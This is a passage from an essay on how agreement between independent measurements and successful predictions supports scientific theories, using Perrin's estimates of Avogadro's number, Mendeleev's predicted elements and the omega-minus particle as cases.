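| Radium and polonium | charge 6.25, helium 6.4, radium lost 7.1, heat released 6.0 | a correct count of the particles given off |

The brightness of the sky gives a value for N because air scatters a little sunlight sideways, blue light more than red. Lord Rayleigh showed that molecules could do this without any dust. For a given amount of air, fewer and larger molecules would make the sky brighter, so N can be calculated by comparing the brightness of the sky with that of the sun. The measurement needs very clean air. An early attempt on Monte Rosa in the Alps gave a value between 3 and 15 × 10²³. Léon Brillouin's later observations there gave about 6 × 10²³, which Perrin marked with a question mark.

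The route through heat radiation started from Max Planck's formula for the light inside a hot, closed furnace. The formula contains N and one other unknown constant, so measuring brightness at two wavelengths or temperatures is enough to find both.

The helium route comes closest to counting atoms directly. Radium gives off fast particles that turn out to be helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger let a small share of them into a chamber where each one made the needle of an electrometer jump, and calculated that a gram of radium emits 34 billion a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Chemists collected the helium and measured 39 cubic millimetres a year from each gram of radium, so that volume holds 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms. A gram-molecule of helium, like that of any gas, fills 22,400 cubic centimetres and therefore contains 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. Marie Curie and André Debierne repeated the experiment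 with polonium and got 6.5 × 10²³.

The highest of the thirteen values is 25% above the lowest. Their average is 6.6 × 10²³, about 10% above the modern figure, and eleven of them are too high. Perrin's preferred value of 6.85 × 10²³ was 14% too high. These measurements are far less precise than those of modern physics, but in 1900 people could reasonably doubt that any such number existed.

### How many of the thirteen are independent?

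One can check whether two methods are independent by listing the assumptions, data and instruments they share, and asking of each item whether an error in it would push both results the same way. If it would, their agreement is no evidence that the item is sound, and somebody has to check it separately.

For Perrin's grains, the radius was one such item. The height formula uses the cube of the radius and the displacement formula uses the radius itself, so a radius 4% too small would make the value of N from heights about 13% too high and the value from displacements only 4% too high. The near-perfect agreement between the two values therefore supports the radius. Perrin had also measured the radius by drying grains in rows and measuring the rows, by counting the grains in a known weight of resin, and by timing how fast a cloud of them sank. Only the last method uses Stokes's law, so when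 the results agreed to within about 1% in his two best preparations, this tested whether the law applied to jiggling grains, which other physicists had questioned.

The assumption that grains and molecules share energy equally was harder to test. If a grain had only half the average energy of a molecule, the grains would crowd twice as closely towards the bottom, and their squared displacements would be half as large. Both formulas would then give twice the true N, and so would the one for diffusion, so these routes would agree closely even if energy were shared unequally. Perrin's changes of grain size help a little. N stayed about the same while the volume of the grains varied by a factor of 90,000, so large and small grains must have the same average energy, but this does not show that molecules have it too.

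Only routes outside the family can show that. The helium count does not involve the energy of grains, and it gave a value within about 10% of theirs. Heat radiation is a more interesting check, because Planck's formula contradicts equal sharing for rapid vibrations. If the average energy were the same at every frequency, a furnace would give off unlimited amounts of light at short wavelengths. Yet the number from Planck's theory was close to the number from grains, which do obey equal sharing.

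The four radium and polonium values are not independent, because each is proportional to the number of particles counted. A count 10% too high would raise them all by 10%. Erich Regener had also counted the particles by watching for the tiny flashes they make on a screen, and the two methods agreed. That makes the count trustworthy, but the four values still depend on it and should be treated as one route. Perrin's thirteen routes amount to about six independent ones. If each of the six could have given any value from 10²² to 10²⁴, with equal chances for equal proportional ranges, the chance of one landing in a band as narrow as Perrin's would be about 1 in 20, and the chance of the other five all landing in the same band as the first would be about 1 in 3 million.

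Results can also agree because researchers adjust them to match. Coko stresses that most of the early values came from researchers who did not know one another's results, which Perrin considered lucky. In 1908 the values from the charge of the electron ranged from 4.3 to 9.6 × 10²³, those from heat radiation were 6.1 and 7.7 × 10²³, and Perrin's was 7.05 × 10²³. Given this spread, nobody seems to have been adjusting them to match.

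Coko is less convincing when he says that nobody adjusted the final list. The American physicist Robert Millikan had measured the charge on single oil drops in air, and his first figure implied N = 5.9 × 10²³. Perrin distrusted Millikan's correction to Stokes's law, so he had a colleague in his laboratory repeat the work, which gave 6.9. He then used the new correction to raise Millikan's value to 6.5. Perrin's final table listed 6.8. Millikan meanwhile raised his own figure by 2%, almost exactly to the modern value. Perrin had a physical reason for his adjustment, and his case did not depend on it, since 5.9 would also have fitted the list quite well. But the adjustment moved Millikan's result towards Perrin's own and away from the modern value.

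### What the agreement proved

Perrin thought the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty", and most of the remaining sceptics came to accept that molecules exist. Philosophers have since disagreed about why the agreement should have persuaded them.

Wesley Salmon answers that the agreement would be an astonishing coincidence unless all these phenomena had a common cause, the molecules. Deborah Mayo looks instead at how severely Perrin tested the claim that molecules cause Brownian motion. Some of his checks suit her reading. In one, he redrew 500 displacements as if they all started from one point, and they scattered around it in the proportions that chance predicts. Currents in the water would have spoiled the pattern. Robert Hudson thinks that the height experiment provided the main evidence, and that Perrin used it to check the other methods. But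 that experiment relied on equal sharing, which it could not test.

Stathis Psillos defends the Bayesian reading, which treats Perrin's work as a crucial experiment. On this reading, the measured N was probable if molecules exist and very improbable if they do not, so it greatly raised the probability that they exist. Peter Achinstein's reconstruction also uses probabilities and assumes that atoms were already fairly likely to exist before Perrin began. Van Fraassen finds this a surprising premise for an argument meant to establish their existence.

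Van Fraassen rejects the question. In his view, a theory must tie each of its quantities to measurements, and different measurements of the same quantity must agree. The kinetic theory had lacked this "empirical grounding", and Perrin supplied it. But each measurement counts as a measurement of N only if one already accepts the theory's equations, and Perrin took molecules for granted. He also modelled them as hard, elastic spheres, though physicists already knew this was not quite right. Van Fraassen concludes that Perrin showed atomic theory to be the right way to do physics, and that any stronger reading of his work is a philosophical interpretation.

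Perrin gave van Fraassen some support by pointing out that anyone could eliminate N from the thirteen equations and keep twelve that contain only observable quantities. We could use one of these to predict how fast grains spread through water, given the brightness of yellow light from a furnace. Someone who believed only the twelve equations would expect the same results as someone who believed in molecules, so van Fraassen is right that no experiment of this kind can favour one of them over the other.

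The agreement counted heavily against the view that matter is continuous, which gave no reason to expect measurements on furnaces to be connected with measurements on grains. Someone who accepts the twelve equations linking the measurements, but not atoms, has to accept twelve unexplained connections, while an atomist needs only one number. That seems a good reason to prefer atoms, though it is a judgement about explanations rather than a measurement. The agreement does not support everything in Perrin's models. Atoms did not have to be hard spheres, just as light waves did not need an ether, but the thirteen routes did depend on matter coming in countable units, and Rutherford and Geiger had already recorded some of these units arriving one at a time.

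Coko (2019), in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, argues that philosophers went wrong by reading only the finished version of the argument. Perrin's plan went back to 1901, when he wrote that the kinetic theory deserved little credit for explaining facts it had been built to explain, and that values from unrelated phenomena would be much better evidence. He first set out to compare a grain's energy with a molecule's, and N became his main concern only after that succeeded. On this account, the agreement supported both the values and the assumptions behind them. Duhem had said that a failed experiment cannot show which assumption is at fault, but when methods with different assumptions agree, none of those assumptions is likely to be badly wrong. This is a fair account of what Perrin achieved, but only for the assumptions that differ between the methods.

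### Agreement without measurement

In early string theory, several derivations gave the same number without anyone measuring it. Around 1970 physicists were trying to describe the particles inside atomic nuclei as tiny vibrating strings. In 1971 Claud Lovelace found that one calculation of how strings interact made sense only if space and time had 26 dimensions in all. Within two years Peter Goddard and Charles Thorn, and separately Richard Brower, had proved that the theory avoids negative probabilities in up to 26 dimensions but not in more, and another calculation had shown that a quantum string obeys special relativity only in exactly 26. In 1981 Alexander Polyakov got 26 again by a new method. A version of the theory that also describes matter particles such as electrons gives 10.

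These derivations use quite different mathematics and agree on a number as unusual as 26, but they all start from the same theory, a string that obeys quantum mechanics and relativity. They would agree even if nature contained no strings. By the test applied to Perrin's routes, they share the one assumption in question. Their agreement is good evidence that the algebra is correct and that the theory requires 26 dimensions. It also counts slightly in the theory's favour that no contradiction appeared, since a self-contradictory theory could not be true. But the agreement gives almost no reason to think that the world has 26 dimensions, and nobody has observed more than four.

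The same distinction applies to Perrin's own subject. Marian Smoluchowski derived a law for the displacement of grains, much like Einstein's, by a different argument. Their agreement made it more likely that the law followed from the motion of molecules, but it left open whether real grains obeyed it. In 1908 Henri's film seemed to show that they did not, but Perrin's measurements later showed that they did.

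## Mendeleev's missing elements

Perrin worked with equations that physicists had derived from a picture of molecules in motion. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted new elements from a table of the known ones, without an equation or a picture of the underlying physics. By 1871 he had used gaps in the table to describe three elements that nobody had seen, and chemists found all three within fifteen years. He also predicted many others, a good number of which do not exist.

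### A pattern without a mechanism

An element's atomic weight is the weight of its atom on a scale where hydrogen is about 1. Mendeleev put the elements in order of atomic weight and found that similar ones recurred at intervals. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), he called this dependence of an element's properties on its weight the "periodic law". The pattern is clearest near the beginning of the sequence. The top line of the table gives the form of oxide he assigned to each column, with R standing for the element.

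| R₂O | RO | R₂O₃ | RO₂ | R₂O₅ | RO₃ | R₂O₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium 7 | Beryllium 9.4 | Boron 11 | Carbon 12 | Nitrogen 14 | Oxygen 16 | Fluorine 19 |
| Sodium 23 | Magnesium 24 | Aluminium 27.4 | Silicon 28 | Phosphorus 31 | Sulphur 32 | Chlorine 35.5 |

Each element in the second row resembles the one above it. Chemists already knew most of these similarities and had measured the weights for other reasons. If the second seven had come in a random order, the chance of their matching the first seven would have been 1 in 5,040. Mendeleev did have to choose a weight for beryllium, which many chemists put at nearly 14. Without beryllium the chance is 1 in 720, which is still strong evidence for a real pattern.

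Nobody could have seen the pattern clearly much earlier, because chemists disagreed about atomic weights until the 1860s. Mendeleev gave an example in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, an 1889 London lecture with the same title as his 1871 paper. In order of atomic weight, the similar metals potassium (39), rubidium (85) and caesium (133) are each followed by a metal from another similar set, calcium (40), strontium (87) and barium (137). Many chemists had used half the correct weights for the second set (20, 43.5 and 68.5), and with those figures the pattern disappears. The better weights came largely from Avogadro's hypothesis about gases, so the evidence for them did not rely on the table.

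Mendeleev never found a formula for the periodic law that would give an element's properties from its weight, and he drew about 65 versions of the table. He also did not know why properties recurred. In 1889 he compared this with gravity, whose cause was also unknown, but Newton's law at least let astronomers calculate the strength of gravity exactly.

Other people offered formulas for atomic weights. In 1886 E. J. Mills wrote each one as 15(*n* − 0.9375ᵗ), choosing whole numbers *n* and *t* for each element. For oxygen, *n* = 2 and *t* = 1 give 15.94. But for any weight, real or invented, some choice of *n* and *t* comes within half a unit, so the good fit was not evidence for the formula.

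### Averaging the neighbours

Mendeleev estimated the properties of a missing element from its four neighbours, the two beside it in its row and the ones above and below it in its column. He tested this on selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew to be about 79. The atomic weights of its neighbours, sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), average 78.6.

One of the missing elements belonged directly below silicon, and he called it eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit word for "one". Silicon weighs 28, tin, on the other side of the gap, weighs 118, and arsenic, to the right, weighs 75. The place to the left was also empty, but he had already estimated that element, eka-aluminium, at 68. The average is

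(28 + 118 + 68 + 75) / 4 = 72.25

and he published 72. The estimate does not depend much on the neighbour he had to guess, since the three known ones alone average 73.7. The real element, germanium, weighs 72.6.

Mendeleev estimated eka-silicon's density from its atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Silicon has an atomic volume of 11 and tin has 16, while zinc, arsenic and selenium, in eka-silicon's row, have 9, 14 and 18. He settled on 13 for eka-silicon. Dividing its estimated atomic weight of 72 by 13 gives a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

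Mendeleev seldom showed his working, and he did not always follow his own rule. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, applied the rule to eka-aluminium using the atomic weights known at the time and got 70.9. Mendeleev had published 68, and he never explained the difference.

Mendeleev also used the table to correct the weights of known elements. A chemist could measure how much of an element combined with a fixed amount of oxygen, but needed the oxide's formula to turn this into an atomic weight. For indium the measured figure was about 38, so its atomic weight could be 38, 76, 114, 152 or 190, depending on the formula. Only 114 matched a gap with suitable neighbours, between cadmium (112) and tin (118). Later measurements of the heat needed to warm indium supported this choice.

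Mendeleev's predictions took more than one attempt. *Mendeleev, Meyer, and Atomic Volumes* (Girolami and Mainz, 2019) translates a talk of August 1869 in which he accepted an atomic weight of 75.6 for indium as roughly right. He suggested that impurities might have raised the figure from about 70, which would have put indium in the gap that gallium later filled. In the same talk he made his first predictions about properties other than atomic weight, giving two missing elements a density of about 6.

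### The three famous elements

Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875, Lars Fredrik Nilson discovered scandium in 1879 and Clemens Winkler discovered germanium in 1886. The table compares Mendeleev's predictions with modern measurements. Densities are in grams per cubic centimetre.

| Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium (gallium): atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
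| Density | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Density of oxide | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | between 155 and 660 °C | 30 °C |
| Eka-boron (scandium): atomic weight | 44 | 45.0 |
| Formula of oxide | Eb₂O₃ | Sc₂O₃ |
| Eka-silicon (germanium): atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Density of oxide | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Boiling point of chloride | under 100 °C | 86.5 °C |

The densities of metals range from about 0.5 to 22.6 g/cm³. A random guess, spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, would come within 4% of the right density about once in 50 tries. Mendeleev's predictions were that close for both gallium and germanium. The two successes are not fully independent, because the elements are neighbours and he used the same method for both.

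He got other properties wrong. Gallium melts in the hand, although aluminium and indium, the elements above and below it in the periodic table, melt at 660 and 155 °C. Mendeleev later argued that this low melting point was to be expected, but he had never used that argument before, and Scerri and Worrall dismiss it as ad hoc. He also expected hydrogen sulphide to precipitate scandium from solution, which it does not, and expected eka-silicon to be very hard to melt, but germanium melts at about 940 °C.

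Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium from the lines in its spectrum, without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. When Mendeleev announced that gallium was eka-aluminium, Lecoq de Boisbaudran suspected him of trying to claim the discovery and insisted that its properties differed from the predicted ones. He had measured a density of 4.7 g/cm³. Mendeleev replied that it should be about 5.9 and that the sample was probably impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified more gallium, measured again and got 5.9.

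By then he knew what answer Mendeleev expected, the same situation that worried Dennis Sciama about the eclipse results. Scerri and Worrall think he is very unlikely to have adjusted his result, because he kept insisting that the table had not helped him. Modern measurements also give 5.9, which removes the doubt.

Chemists at first disagreed about where germanium belonged. According to *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018), some took it for a missing relative of antimony, and Mendeleev himself suggested a relative of cadmium. Victor von Richter and Lothar Meyer recognised it as eka-silicon.

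These predictions were also hard to refute. Astronomers could test the bending of starlight on a known date, but Mendeleev could not say where or when an element would be found. A chemist who searched a hundred minerals without finding eka-silicon would have proved little. The risk was that someone would discover an element of about that weight with different properties from those he predicted.

### The rest of the record

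Mendeleev predicted only a place in the periodic table and an atomic weight for several other missing elements. Stewart counts five of these predictions as successes. The last column of the accompanying table shows which elements on either side of each gap chemists already knew.

| Mendeleev's name and weight | Element and weight | Known neighbours in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Eka-manganese, 100 | Technetium, 98 | molybdenum and ruthenium |
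| Tri-manganese, 190 | Rhenium, 186 | tungsten and osmium |
| Eka-tantalum, 235 | Protactinium, 231 | thorium and uranium |
| Dvi-tellurium, 212 | Polonium, 209 | bismuth only |
| Dvi-caesium, 220 | Francium, 223 | none |

Five more predictions, with atomic weights from 140 to 175, failed because they fell among the rare earths, a group of about fifteen metals with nearly the same chemistry, most of them still undiscovered in 1871. In the rows Mendeleev knew well, a reactive metal like potassium appeared every 17 places. He assumed this would continue after caesium (133), so he expected another such metal at about 175. But the rare earths make that stretch of the table much longer, and the next such metal is francium, at 223. He also expected relatives of niobium, molybdenum, cadmium and iodine in the same stretch, where there are only rare earths.

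The other failures came late in his life. By then chemists had discovered the noble gases, a very unreactive family that includes helium and argon. Mendeleev thought the ether of the wave theory of light might be a still lighter member of the family. To estimate its atomic weight, he compared each noble gas with the next lighter one. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He extended the series to a ratio of 23.6 between helium and the new element. Helium's atomic weight is 4, so the new element's would be 4/23.6, or 0.17.

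No known element on the far side of the gap constrained that figure. The ratio had grown 4.4-fold at the last step, and the same growth again would have given a ratio of 42 and a weight of about 0.1. Mendeleev argued from the speed of the particles that the weight was less than a millionth of hydrogen's. He predicted a second element at about 0.4, which he identified with "coronium", the supposed source of a green line in the light of the sun's corona. The line comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons. He also left room for six elements between hydrogen and lithium, including one that would make the number of halogens (the family of fluorine and chlorine) equal to the number of alkali metals (the family of sodium and potassium).

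People count Mendeleev's record differently. Eric Scerri's score-card has eight successes and seven failures, and he concludes that a success rate of about half is not outstanding. Stewart, who quotes the score-card, sees the seven failures as one mistake repeated five times and two irrelevancies, and thinks Mendeleev comes off with a great deal of credit. In a comment on Oxford University Press's *Dmitri Mendeleev's lost elements*, Scerri gives the totals as 18 predicted and 9 found.

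Stewart is right that the five rare-earth failures share one cause, so they are much weaker evidence against Mendeleev's method than five separate errors would be. The eight successes are not separate tests either. Stewart's case for setting aside the ether and coronium is weaker. He says that Mendeleev's reasoning did not connect them to any known element, but Mendeleev derived their weights from ratios between known elements. Mendeleev also took them seriously, writing in 1904 that it seemed "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen existed. These two failures show that the method was unreliable at the edge of the table, though they came too late to affect whether chemists accepted it in the 1880s.

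The position of each gap explains Mendeleev's record better than his overall success rate does. Of the fifteen predictions on Scerri's score-card, six were for elements with close known neighbours on both sides in the row: gallium, germanium, scandium, technetium, rhenium and protactinium. All six succeeded. Only two of the other nine did, polonium and francium. Scerri and Worrall allow in a footnote that interpolation (estimating between known cases) may deserve more confidence than extrapolation (estimating beyond them). They add that Mendeleev was not entirely successful anywhere, which is true of the detailed properties he predicted. But his predictions of an element's existence and weight succeeded much more often when he was interpolating.

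Interpolation had limits too. It worked for density, which changes fairly smoothly across that part of the table, but failed for gallium's melting point, which does not. It could also fill only the gaps Mendeleev could see, and he had no idea that a whole column, the noble gases, was missing from the middle of his table. In 1881 the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz pointed out that cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight, so if chemists had not known of cobalt, nobody would have noticed a gap.

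Chemists and physicists have now filled every place in the periodic table up to oganesson, the heaviest known element, so predictions of new elements must extrapolate beyond it. According to Seifert, in *Prediction and discovery in the search for chemical elements*, researchers who hope to make heavier elements rely on models of the atomic nucleus, because the table does not show which nuclei would last long enough to detect. Very heavy elements may also not resemble the others in their column. Stewart cites studies in which flerovium, which sits below lead, seems to behave like a noble gas.

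### What convinced the chemists

The philosopher Patrick Maher, whose coin-toss example supports giving extra weight to predictions, also used Mendeleev's case in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). He says that chemists were sceptical in 1871, when the table held 62 elements, and much more confident after the discovery of gallium and scandium. He argues that two more elements could not explain such a change unless it mattered that Mendeleev had predicted them. Many chemists had doubted that looking for patterns among the elements was a reliable method. When John Newlands presented an earlier arrangement in 1866, somebody asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. In Maher's view, Mendeleev's successes showed that the method was reliable.

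Scerri and Worrall reply that Maher's evidence for a sudden change is thin, consisting only of the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882. But Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had published much the same table without predicting new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and does not mention gallium or scandium. They also point out that Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium independently of the table and could as easily have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published the table. They think it bizarre that gallium would have supported the table less in that case.

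The best numbers come from the historian Stephen Brush, who surveyed journals and textbooks from 1871 to 1890 and found that interest in the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. Scerri and Worrall reexamined his figures and found that 132 of the 197 journal articles that mention the law, and 33 of the 76 textbooks, do not mention the successful predictions. They take this as evidence against a special role for prediction, but it is weak evidence, since a textbook usually explains the table without arguing for it. The other 43 textbooks did mention two or three rare elements, which suggests that many chemists were impressed by the predictions. Brush himself ranked the ordering of the known elements first among the reasons for accepting the law, the corrected atomic weights second and the new elements third.

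Mendeleev's corrections to atomic weights also count as successful predictions. Beryllium's weight was either about 9 or nearly 14, and only 9 fitted the table. Nilson and Otto Petterson had argued for the higher figure and expected to find it, but when they measured the density of beryllium chloride vapour, the weight came out at 9. Their method relied on Avogadro's hypothesis and made no use of the table, so the prediction could easily have failed.

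Tellurium shows that a wrong prediction can appear to be confirmed. Its measured atomic weight of 128 put it after iodine, although its chemistry put it before. Mendeleev said that the true weight must lie between 123 and 126. Bohuslav Brauner, who supported the periodic law, measured it again and got about 125, and in 1889 Mendeleev reported this as a confirmation. Tellurium's atomic weight is actually 127.6, which is close to the old figure and higher than iodine's 126.9.

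Scerri and Worrall's main example of accommodation is argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. Its density implied a molecular weight of 40, and the ratio of its two heat capacities was 1.66, the value kinetic theory gives for a gas of single atoms. Its atomic weight was therefore about 40 too, and the table had no room for an element of that weight next to potassium (39.1) and calcium (40.1). Mendeleev suggested that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. The physicist Arthur Rücker told the Royal Society that the periodic law was only an empirical rule that scientists could give up without upsetting mechanics, but that they would believe in it more strongly if it survived.

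Ramsay placed argon and helium in a new column between the halogens and the alkali metals. Mendeleev accepted this in 1900 and later called it a "glorious confirmation". Scerri and Worrall agree that fitting these gases into the table counted as much as the predictions. They argue that the new column had to leave all the other regularities intact, and that each noble gas had to have a weight between those of its two neighbours. In 1897 Ramsay predicted a noble gas of weight 20, and the next year he and Morris Travers found neon.

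Argon is a poor example of this. Its atomic weight, 39.9, is higher than that of potassium, which comes after it, so it broke the ordering by weight that the column was supposed to satisfy. Mendeleev's 1904 table lists its weight as 38. Ramsay also used argon to create the column, so by Worrall's test it gave the table little support. Neon, krypton and xenon gave more support because they fit into the column afterwards without further adjustment.

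An anonymous referee made a different objection to an earlier version of the argument, saying that argon was unknown when Mendeleev drew up the table, so finding a place for it confirmed an implied prediction that new elements would fit. Scerri and Worrall answer that creationists can also find a place for any new fossil, by saying that God made the rocks that way. Like Popper, they ask for other testable consequences.

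They seem right that the ordering of the known elements was strong evidence by itself, given the odds of 1 in 720, and that nobody has shown a sudden conversion. But prediction had a particular use in this case. Mendeleev had no formula, kept redrawing the table and changed some of the weights, so he could have fitted it to the elements he knew. He could not have fitted the 1871 version to gallium, scandium or germanium, which had not yet been discovered. The chemist Per Cleve, who matched scandium with eka-boron, wrote in 1879 that scandium was of great interest because Mendeleev had predicted it.

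### Atomic number

In 1913 and 1914 the English physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that elements give off when electrons strike them. The square root of the X-ray frequency rose by nearly the same amount from each element to the next, so he could number the elements without using their weights. An element's number, called its atomic number, is the number of protons, or positive charges, in its nucleus.

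Atomic weight usually rises with atomic number, which is why Mendeleev's ordering by weight worked so well. But weight also depends on the number of neutrons in the nucleus, which can vary between atoms of the same element. Argon on Earth is mostly a heavy form and potassium mostly a light one, so argon weighs more even though its atomic number is 18 and potassium's is 19. Tellurium is 52 and iodine 53, so Mendeleev had ordered them correctly, though his reason for doing so was mistaken.

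Atomic number also let scientists count the gaps instead of guessing at them. Up to gold, Moseley found three missing numbers, 43, 61 and 75, which researchers later identified as technetium, promethium and rhenium. Hydrogen is 1, so no element can come before it, and only helium can come between hydrogen and lithium, which is 3.

Quantum theory later explained why properties recur. A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, and its chemistry depends mainly on the outermost electrons, whose arrangement repeats as the number of electrons grows. The first six rows of the periodic table have 2, 8, 8, 18, 18 and 32 elements. The row that begins with caesium is the first with 32, and its 14 extra places hold the rare earths, where Mendeleev had expected the shorter pattern to continue.

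## The omega-minus particle, and the proton decay that was not seen

In the early 1960s physicists sorted the particles smaller than atoms into families, much as chemists had sorted the elements, and noticed an empty place in a family of ten. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found the missing particle, the omega-minus, in 1964. Ten years later two theorists used the same kind of mathematics to build larger families, and concluded that the proton, which every atom contains, must eventually decay. Experimenters have watched huge tanks of water since the 1980s and have not yet seen a proton decay.

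### Families of fixed size

By the 1950s physicists had found particles that collisions produced easily but that took trillions of times longer to decay than expected. Rosner's *The Eightfold Way* describes Murray Gell-Mann and Kazuo Nishijima's proposed explanation, which gave each particle a whole number called strangeness. The strong force, which binds atomic nuclei and produces most particles in collisions, leaves total strangeness unchanged, so a collision that makes a particle of strangeness −1 must also make one of +1. If there is no lighter particle to carry its strangeness, a strange particle can decay only through the weak force, which can change strangeness by one unit but acts much more slowly.

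In 1961 Gell-Mann and the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman separately proposed that the strong force treats certain groups of particles almost alike. This symmetry, called SU(3), allows families of only certain sizes, including 1, 8, 10 and 27. It also fixes the charge and strangeness of every member. Eight known particles, including the proton and neutron, exactly filled a family of eight.

Nine other particles fitted a family of ten. The masses here are the ones the Brookhaven team used. They are in MeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. A proton's mass is 938 MeV.

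| Particles | Strangeness | Charges | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0 | −1, 0, +1, +2 | 1,238 |
| Sigma-star | −1 | −1, 0, +1 | 1,385 |
| Xi-star | −2 | −1, 0 | 1,532 |
| Missing | −3 | −1 | ? |

The rows have four, three and two members, and a row of one completes the triangle. Quarks, which Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed in 1964, explain the total of ten. If each particle contains three quarks, and each quark is up, down or strange, there are ten possible combinations, ignoring order. The missing particle is the one with three strange quarks.

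An article from Caltech compared the gap to the gaps in Mendeleev's table. But Mendeleev did not know how many places his table should have, while the symmetry fixed the number of particles in each family. If the nine particles belonged to a family of ten, the tenth had to exist.

### Working out the missing mass

If the symmetry were exact, all ten particles would have the same mass. Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo assumed that it fails in the simplest way the mathematics allows, and derived a formula for the masses within a family:

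M = a + bY + c[I(I + 1) − Y²/4]

For these particles, Y is strangeness plus 1, and I is chosen so that a row has 2I + 1 members. The constants a, b and c differ from family to family.

The family of eight alone also provides a test of the formula. For these particles, the formula implies that twice the sum of the nucleon and xi masses equals the sigma mass plus three times the lambda mass. With modern values, the two sides are 4,514 and 4,540 MeV, which agree to within 0.6%.

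In the family of ten, I = 1 + Y/2. Substituting this into the bracket cancels the Y² terms and leaves 2 + 3Y/2, so the mass changes by the same amount from each row to the next. The two known steps are both 147 MeV, so the missing particle should have a mass of 1,532 + 147 = 1,679 MeV. Physicists predicted about 1,680 MeV. The masses of the delta and sigma-star set the size of the step, so the mass of the xi-star was already a test of the formula, and the mass of the missing particle would be a second.

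Gell-Mann announced the prediction at a conference in Geneva in 1962 and named the particle omega, after the last letter of the Greek alphabet. Lipkin, in *From Sakata Model to Goldberg-Ne'eman Quarks and Nambu QCD Phenomenology*, credits Sheldon Glashow and J. J. Sakurai with the first published calculation. Sakurai later told Lipkin that they had never claimed credit because they were embarrassed to have put numbers into the formula without noticing that it reduces to equal steps.

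The symmetry also fixed the omega-minus's charge at −1, its strangeness at −3 and its spin, a measure of built-in rotation, at 3/2, and it allowed no version with a different charge. To decay through the strong force, the particle would have to turn into lighter particles with a total strangeness of −3. The lightest suitable pair, a xi and a kaon, has a combined mass of about 1,810 MeV, which is more than the omega-minus's predicted mass. The omega-minus would therefore have to decay through the weak force and should last about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, long enough to travel a few centimetres and leave a visible track. The other nine members last about 10⁻²³ seconds, in which light travels about the width of a proton.

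### One event in 100,000 pictures

According to *An introduction to the quark model* (2012), some physicists doubted that anyone could easily produce and detect the particle. But experimenters could use its predicted properties to plan the search. To make an omega-minus by firing negative kaons at protons, they also had to make two kaons of strangeness +1. Given the masses, the beam needed a momentum of at least about 3.2 GeV/c (a GeV is 1,000 MeV), and Brookhaven's beam had 5.0 GeV/c.

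The team of 33 physicists sent the beam into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three* (1964), by Barnes, Connolly and colleagues, reports that they had taken about 100,000 pictures, searched part of them, and found one event.

In that picture the new particle travelled about 2.5 centimetres before it decayed into a negative pion and a neutral xi. The xi decayed into a lambda and a neutral pion, the lambda into a proton and another negative pion, and the neutral pion into two gamma rays. Gamma rays leave no trail, but by luck both turned into electron-positron pairs inside the chamber, so the team could measure them and work back through the decays. Together the gamma rays gave a mass of 135.1 ± 1.5 MeV, which matches the neutral pion. The next two masses were 1,116 ± 2 MeV and 1,316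 ± 4 MeV, which match the lambda and the xi. Combining the xi with the first negative pion gave a mass of 1,686 ± 12 MeV for the new particle.

The team inferred the particle's strangeness from its decay. It lasted about 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds and decayed into particles with a total strangeness of −2. The weak force changes strangeness by one unit, so the original particle had a strangeness of either −1 or −3. A particle of that mass with strangeness −1 would have decayed quickly through the strong force, so its strangeness had to be −3.

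Later measurements put the mass at 1,672.45 ± 0.29 MeV, about 0.5% below the prediction. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a false theory that was equally likely to put the particle anywhere between the xi-star and the 1,810 MeV limit for a long life would come within 12 MeV of the right answer about one time in twelve. The stronger evidence was that a particle with strangeness −3 existed and lived long enough to leave a track. The spin was not part of the evidence in 1964. *Review of Particle Physics* (Caso, 1998) notes that experiments did not rule out a spin of 1/2 until 1978, when the results were consistent with 3/2.

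The main rival to the family of ten put the delta and the sigma-star in a family of 27, and a faulty experiment had made it seem the better fit. In a family of ten, the sigma-star should decay into a sigma and a pion about 15% as often as into a lambda and a pion, while in the family of 27 it should never decay into a sigma and a pion. The experiment measured 4 ± 4%, and Lipkin recalls that this result kept his group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel from predicting the xi-star and the omega-minus. Later experiments measured 13 ± 2%.

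The omega-minus alone could not rule out the family of 27, which also allows particles of strangeness −3, though in three charges instead of one. But that family also needs particles of strangeness +1, which experimenters looked for and did not find. According to Lipkin, this absence and the omega-minus together settled the matter. The omega-minus also counted against a suggestion that the strong force could change strangeness by four units, because the particle would then have decayed too quickly to leave a track.

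### Putting quarks and electrons in one family

The omega-minus seemed to contain three strange quarks in the same state, which quantum physics forbids for particles of their kind. Physicists concluded that quarks also differ in a property they called colour, which has three values. By the early 1970s they had a theory in which the strong force works by changing the colours of quarks, somewhat as the weak force changes an electron into a neutrino.

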